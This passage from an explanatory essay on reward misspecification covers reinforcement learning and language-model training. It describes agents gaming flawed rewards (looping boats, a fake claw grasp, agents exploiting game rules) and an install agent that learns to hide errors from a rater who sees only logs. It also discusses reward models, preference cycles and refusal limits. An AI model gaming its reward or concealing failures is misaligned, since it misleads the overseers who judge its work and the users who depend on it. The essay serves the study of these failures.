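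The simpler reward had a practical drawback, since an agent that never finishes a race never earns a point and has nothing to learn from. NetHack, a dungeon game, has the same problem. A program can easily detect a win, but wins are so rare that researchers usually train agents on the game's score. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed near the top of the dungeon and killed monsters there.

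In the boat race, the designers could have rewarded each bit of progress along the course and subtracted the same amount for going backward. The rewards from a loop in the lagoon would then add up to zero, apart from the effect of discounting. Similarly, the StarCraft designers could have subtracted a point of reward for each shield point an enemy recovered.

A reward that can depend on the past can still be designed carelessly. The reward in Pokémon already depended on history, as a reward for exploring new places should, because a program compared each screen with a stored set of earlier ones. But the threshold for counting a screen as new was so low that moving flowers counted as a new place. When the designer, Peter Whidden, raised the threshold, the agent began to explore the rest of the map.

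In the Oracle task, a method with an unprecedented 40% success rate turned out to be using the mold. The agent never left the first level, but the Oracle is always between levels 4 and 9, so a reward that also checked the level would have ruled out this trick. Earlier agents hadn't discovered it, which suggests that the reward's designers lacked experience more than care.

The claw is the only case that involves inexpressibility. A reward defined on the positions of the claw and the object could easily distinguish a real grasp from a fake one. But the people judging the robot saw it from a single angle, and if a real grasp and a fake one produce the same picture, any reward defined on the picture gives them the same value. Adding visual cues for depth solved the problem by changing the information available to the judges.

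These cases don't show how often each cause occurs, because Dharna and colleagues looked for surprising stories, and inexpressible tasks may lead to failures that nobody finds surprising. For example, a robot that brings coffee every morning looks as if it is working, even if it is failing at the intended task.

### How designers arrive at their rewards

Studies of designers suggest that many of them go straight to editing the reward. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, asked researchers how they had chosen the rewards in published work on self-driving cars. Researchers described their process for eight publications, and in every case they had used trial and error. They wrote a reward as a weighted sum of several features, trained the car, and adjusted the weights or features until it drove acceptably.

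Knox and colleagues also looked closely at ten papers and found that only one thoroughly described its reward function, discount, time step and conditions for ending a run. They had to get the missing details from the papers' authors. They suspected that papers with such omissions were also more likely to have badly designed rewards, but hadn't tested this. Their counts describe how researchers worked at the time and don't measure how often the resulting rewards were wrong.

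Serena Booth, Knox and others examined the same habit in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). The two dangers in its subtitle are overfitting and invalid task specifications.

If no reward function can express the task, a designer can keep adjusting weights indefinitely. Alice's solar-powered robot uses too much power if the reward gives power too little weight, and delivers nothing if it gives power too much weight. After each change, she sees a new failure that a small adjustment in the other direction seems likely to fix. She could go on for weeks without finding out that no weight singles out the mixture she wants.

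### Repairing a reward with preferences

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues developed a method that automates this kind of editing. The designer supplies an imperfect reward, and a neural network learns a correction, which the program adds to the reward for each transition. In each round:

1. The program trains an agent on the current reward.
2. It records runs by this agent and by a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations.
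3. Someone compares pairs of runs, one from each policy.
4. The program updates the correction to fit all the comparisons so far.

The update keeps the correction small wherever the original reward matches the person's preferences. Where they disagree, it tends to lower the reward for the worse run instead of raising it for the better one. This helps when designers have accidentally rewarded something bad, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think is the most common kind of mistake.

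They tested the method on four simulated tasks whose original rewards were known to cause trouble:

| Task | Flaw in the original reward | Result of optimising it | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting lockdown rules in a pandemic | Leaves out the political cost | Strict lockdowns even with few infections | 6,241 |
| Giving insulin to a patient with diabetes | Puts the cost of treatment first | Low spending and poor health | 1,521 |
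| Controlling self-driving cars on a highway | Rewards average speed | Cars block the on-ramp so that nobody can merge | 361 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid | Counts tomatoes as watered when the robot stands at a sprinkler | Never waters them all | 361 |

At the numbers of comparisons tested, the method matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch, on all four tasks. On every task except traffic, it was significantly better than each alternative in at least one round. It worked about as well when the reference policy was an untrained network. But it failed on the tomato task when the original reward was also an untrained network, so it needs a designer who can write an informative reward. On the insulin task, training much longer on the repaired reward eventually made the results worse.

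These results show that repair works when a correct reward exists, because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues define the true reward as a function of the current state, action and next state. Any reward of that form equals the original plus some correction of the same form, so a perfect repair is always possible. A program, rather than a person, generated all the comparisons from the true reward, with some random errors.

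The tomato task shows how much this assumption matters. The true reward counts only the first visit to each tomato, so it is Markov only if the state records which of the nine tomatoes the robot has already watered. That gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations for every position of the robot. If the state contained only the robot's position, any reward function that rewarded the first visit would also reward the second.

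One alternative learned a reward from scratch, and after 1,800 comparisons it gave points for standing on any tomato square. The robot then stayed at a single tomato. Better data could have corrected this because the true reward is Markov. If the state had included only the robot's position, the robot might have done the same thing, and no amount of data would have helped.

Other research on misspecified rewards makes similar assumptions. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, the simulated designer's true reward differs from the proxy only in its weights. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* compares pairs of Markov rewards. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, an outcome can be a complete record of what happened, so the past can matter, but the true objective is an average over outcomes, which excludes limits on average power use and goals about what the robot could have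 done. Early and colleagues' experiments with hidden keys and timers are an exception. Most of this evidence therefore concerns carelessness, cost and gaps in experience.

### Isn't the state a design choice too?

One objection is that inexpressibility is just carelessness at an earlier stage, since somebody decided not to give the coffee robot a microphone. If a microphone is cheap and the designer knew the office wanted coffee only on request, the mistake was careless, even though no reward over the four states could have avoided it.

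More broadly, a whole design, consisting of the state, reward, objective and algorithm, is careless if the designer could have chosen a better one with the same knowledge and budget. By this definition, a reward's inability to express the intended task may or may not result from carelessness. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* includes the related point that a reward can, in principle, forbid an agent from tampering with the device that measures its reward if the state captures the effects of tampering.

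But each yes-or-no fact added to the state doubles the number of possible states. A reward over the larger state is harder to write and takes more data to learn, so fixing inexpressibility can add too much work or leave gaps in experience. Designers also often find out which fact was missing only after something has gone wrong, as they did with the claw.

No added state feature would let a reward reproduce Alice's full ranking of policies under her limit on average power use, so her choice of state isn't at fault. But she did choose an algorithm that maximises the expected total of a single reward, and Skalse and Abate note that algorithms for constrained problems already exist. If she knew about them and could have used one, her choice of algorithm was careless in the broader sense.

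It can even be unclear which part of a design was wrong. Dharna and colleagues describe another StarCraft experiment, in which the agents learned to leave the area where they controlled their units. The game's built-in program then took over and fought well, which raised the agents' reward. The researchers changed how the boundary worked. Dharna and colleagues classify this as a flaw in the environment, but say they would have called it a flaw in the reward if the researchers had penalised the agents for leaving.

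Even so, the distinction matters to anyone who can change only one part of the design. Suppose one team chooses a robot's sensors and another tunes the weights in its reward. If no reward based on what the sensors provide can express the task, the second team hasn't been careless, and more careful tuning won't solve the problem. They need to show the first team two runs that look identical to the robot, one where the coffee is wanted and one where it is wasted.

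## Does the problem arise for language models scored on whole responses?

A chatbot's state is text. A language model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token can depend on the prompt and everything written so far. During training, an evaluator reads the prompt and the finished response and gives the response a single score, and the training program makes high-scoring responses more likely.

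The evaluator is often a reward model, a neural network that learns from people's choices between pairs of responses. It uses the same formula as the program for Alice's flower beds, in which the difference between two scores predicts how often people prefer one response to the other. Training a language model with these scores is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The evaluator can also be another language model, or a program that runs tests on code or checks the final answer to a math problem.

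A rubric splits the judgment into several criteria. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) scored long answers on nine criteria, including completeness, factuality and grammar. A simple weighted sum of those scores predicted people's choices about as well as leading language models did.

All these evaluators can use anything in the text, so the feed trial is easy to express here. Suppose Alice accepts British or American spelling as long as the chatbot doesn't mix them. If she scored each word separately and added up the scores, she would have the same problem as with the two flower beds. Scoring the whole response lets her take off a point for mixing.

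A score for the whole response can express any ranking of the possible responses to a prompt. If response length is limited, there are finitely many responses, so Alice can score the worst one 0, the next 1 and so on. Missing memory is a problem only if the evaluator doesn't see all the relevant text. To stop the chatbot from repeating last week's advice, she has to show the evaluator last week's conversation or a summary of it. The remaining obstacles come from goals that involve more than ranking the responses to one prompt, or from facts that the text leaves out.

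### Failures the rater cannot see

Suppose an agent built on a language model can install a piece of software for a user. A working install is worth 6, a failure that the user can see is worth −4, and a failure that the agent has hidden is worth −6, because the user finds out later. Doing nothing is worth 0. A rater sees only a log, which reports a success or an error. It stays silent if the agent did nothing or if it suppressed the error message. The rater assumes that one silent log in ten hides a failure, and so values silence at −0.6. If the install works half the time, the averages are:

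| What the agent does | True value | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 1 | 1 |
| Install and hide errors | 0 | 2.7 |
| Nothing | 0 | −0.6 |

Training on this rater's feedback teaches the agent to hide errors. The example simplifies one from *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024), in which an agent installs graphics software. The paper also describes the opposite case, where a suspicious rater pushes the agent to prove that it did the work by producing long logs that the user doesn't want.

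Lang and colleagues define two faults that a policy can have compared with another policy. In deceptive inflation, the rater overestimates the agent more, and the agent looks better as a result. In overjustification, the rater underestimates the agent less, but the true result is worse. They prove that if what happened fully determines what the rater sees, a policy that looks best but isn't must have at least one of these faults compared with any truly best policy that doesn't look best.

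Lang and colleagues then changed the training to take account of what the rater could see and believed. In four simulated settings, ordinary training always led to the wrong policy, and the adjusted version found the right one in three. It failed in the fourth because a successful install produced the same log whether or not the agent had suppressed errors, so it was impossible to infer from the rater's choices how much they objected to the suppression. They attributed one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback left a similar ambiguity there. The simulated rater's beliefs were also known exactly, which wouldn't be true of a person.

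There may be no better score over the same log. In the table above, Alice has to score silence below −4 to stop the agent from hiding errors. Suppose the install works only 30% of the time on some other machines, which the agent can recognise but the rater can't. Trying there is worth −1 on average, so the agent should do nothing, but it will do so only if silence scores above −1. No score for silence meets both conditions, and changing the scores for the other two logs doesn't help. If the transcript included the commands the agent ran, an ordinary score would be enough.

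This 2024 work used deliberately tiny examples. By 2026, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* listed concealed errors and the exploitation of logs among the typical patterns of reward hacking.

### Variety across responses

Suppose many people ask Alice's chatbot to recommend a novel. She thinks three novels are equally good and wants the chatbot to recommend each about a third of the time. This is the same problem as the prize for Ann or Ben, and no score for single responses solves it.

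Training usually has another ingredient, though, which is a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. With this penalty, the best share for each response is proportional to

(share under the reference model) × e^(score / τ)

where τ is the weight on the penalty. Suppose the reference model recommends two novels equally often and one scores 1 point more. With τ = 1, the chatbot recommends that novel 73% of the time, and with τ = 0.1, more than 99.99% of the time. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, note that τ is typically small in practice, and that a model trained for long enough on a reward then tends to collapse to a single response.

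If all the scores are equal, the chatbot recommends each novel as often as the reference model did, so it recommends the three equally often only if the reference model did. If the reference model recommended the first novel 90% of the time, the chatbot will too.

Alice could have the chatbot recommend three novels in each response, so that the score can check for variety within the text. She could also score a batch of responses together, but the score would then depend on more than a single prompt and response.

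### Several aims in one number

Suppose the chatbot must never give harmful instructions, however helpful they would be. Alice can score harmless responses from 0 to 10 for helpfulness and give every harmful one −20. These scores rank the responses to any prompt correctly, as long as she can tell from the text which ones are harmful.

A reward model may still fail to learn such a score. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes reward models trained on a public dataset in which raters judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The researchers counted how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

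| Training labels | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, using the low end of a range of scores | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The combined model had no information about which criterion the rater had used for each pair, so it blended the two. For the last row, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a model to predict a range of scores for each response and judged the response by the bottom 1% of its range. An answer that is very helpful but harmful has a wide range, so this method penalises it. These figures describe the reward models' preferences, as the researchers didn't train a chatbot with these models.

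In this case, a better score over the same text exists, and better labels would help to find it. That is no longer true if Alice wants as few harmful answers as possible while the chatbot refuses at most 1% of harmless requests. The 1% limit applies to an average over harmless requests, and by Skalse and Abate's theorem a single reward can only combine the two aims as a weighted sum. She can adjust the penalty for harm until the chatbot refuses 1% of harmless requests, but the same penalty may lead it to refuse 5% if people start to ask different questions.

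*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) presents an economic model in which settling on one weighting during training also leaves the system less able to serve other weightings later. This matters most when the aims are likely to change.

Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, keep several aspects of quality separate for longer. Their preference model compares responses on three dimensions learned from people's choices, one of which roughly contrasts safety with directness. For each prompt, the program samples eight responses and measures how far each one beats the others on each dimension. It rescales the three results so that no dimension dominates, then adds them using weights that depend on the prompt. If the differences between responses start to concentrate on one dimension, the program reduces that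 dimension's weight.

This method won 56.51% of comparisons with a reference model's answers, after an adjustment for length, while a standard method with a single score won 41.92%. Both methods started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, and another language model judged the comparisons. The richer preference model alone doesn't explain the gain, because it did worse on this measure than a single score when used with two older training methods. The new method also still adds the dimensions together, so it can trade a little safety for a large gain elsewhere and doesn't express a strict priority.

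### Raters who disagree

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose this information slightly annoys 80% of users, for whom it is worth −1, and is worth 20 to the other 20%. Its average value is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2, so including it does more good than harm. But 80% of users prefer a response without it to one with it, so the reward model learns to score the response without it higher.

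With unlimited data on random pairs, a standard reward model provably ranks responses by the average share of comparisons that each one wins. Voting theorists call this the Borda count, and it does not reflect how strongly anyone feels. There is also a proof that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone.

If Alice wants the greatest average benefit, a score over the same text can express her goal, since she can give the response with the grant information 3.2 more points. The difficulty is finding that number, because she would have to ask users how much the information matters to them. If she wants each student to get the advice that suits them, no score over the same text is enough, because the right response depends on the student's income, which the prompt would have to include.

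### Majorities that run in a cycle

Pooled preferences can also form a cycle, as with the three people whose majority prefers plan A to B, B to C and C to A. Liu and colleagues prove that, if there are no ties, some reward agrees with every majority preference exactly when there is no such cycle. If three equal groups of raters rank three responses in this way, a standard reward model gives all three responses the same score. It therefore predicts an even split for each pair, although the real split is two to one, and no other way of scoring the same text would do better.

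How often cycles occur depends on how much raters agree. When Liu and colleagues assigned random shares to the six possible rankings of three responses, about 6% of the resulting mixtures were cyclic. With at least three raters and rankings drawn from a fairly general random model, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. Real raters probably agree more than these random raters, especially about plainly bad responses.

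A few cyclic votes aren't good evidence of cyclic preferences, because raters are inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days and chose the same side in 68% of 75 cases. If they chose the response they preferred with the same probability every time, that probability would be 80%, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If such a rater truly prefers A to B to C and compares each pair once, the three answers still have a 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% chance of forming a cycle.

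*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) accounts for this kind of noise in 15,001 decisive votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. It fits one score per model, then simulates new votes from those scores 2,000 times. The real votes were more cyclic than chance would explain (p = 0.008). However, the votes came from many people asking different questions. One model might win on code and another on poetry, which could create a cycle between models even if nobody's preferences about the answers to any one question were cyclic.

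The effect on Arena's ranking seems small. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) studied 1.8 million votes and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as predicted from a single score per model. Correcting for such effects roughly halved the error in the predicted odds between related models but hardly changed the order of the leaderboard.

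Some developers therefore keep the single score and change the data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) treats the score as an approximation. It corrects labels or gives them less weight when they form cycles that contradict a reward model trained to match people's judgments. This makes sense if the cycles come from noise, but it would also remove real disagreement between groups.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a cyclic part to the score instead. In the simplest form, each response also has a position on a circle, and it gains an advantage over responses that are less than half a turn behind it. Three responses spaced evenly around the circle then beat each other in a cycle. The circle alone cannot represent a fourth response that beats all three, because no position is ahead of all of them, but a high ordinary score can.

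On a benchmark where the model picks good answers from sets of four, this raised average accuracy from 55.93% to 57.63% for a small model and from 70.10% to 70.95% for a larger one. The benchmark mostly tests whether a model can distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so those gains don't show that people's preferences are cyclic. Huang and colleagues tested cyclic preferences directly only on data they constructed to contain them.

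A designer also has to decide what a chatbot should do when the majority's preferences are cyclic. In Nash learning, developed at Google DeepMind, two copies of a model compete to write the response that people prefer. With the three equal groups, the solution is to give each response a third of the time. But Liu and colleagues prove that if one response wins a majority against each of the others, the solution is always to give that response. So Nash learning wouldn't give Alice her variety of novels if most people slightly preferred the same one.

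### Goals without a true score

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* defines misspecification as a training reward's failure to preserve the order given by a true score r*(x, y), where x is the prompt or the state of the environment and y is the response. This definition assumes that a true score exists.

| Goal | Can a better score over the same text express it? | Does the definition cover it? |
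|---|---|---|
| Don't hide failed installs | No, if the log leaves out the commands | Yes, if x includes what happened on the machine |
| Recommend each novel equally often | No | No |
| Never give harmful instructions | Yes, if the text shows the harm | Yes |
| Refuse at most 1% of harmless requests | No | No |
| Give the advice with the greatest average benefit | Yes | Yes, once someone has decided to average |
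| Follow the majority when it is cyclic | No | No |

Under the goals that the definition leaves out, individual responses have no true score. Whether recommendations are varied depends on the whole set of them, and whether refusals exceed a 1% limit depends on how often the model refuses overall. If majority preferences among responses form a cycle, there is no ranking for the reward to preserve.

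Even when a true score exists, a reward that puts responses in the right order can still favor the wrong chatbot. Suppose a wrong answer is truly worth 0, "I don't know" is worth 1 and a right answer is worth 3, while the reward gives them 0, 2 and 3. On questions where a guess is right half the time, guessing is truly worth 1.5 on average, which is more than saying "I don't know". But the reward for guessing averages 1.5 and the reward for "I don't know" is 2, so training favors the chatbot that Alice ranks lower.
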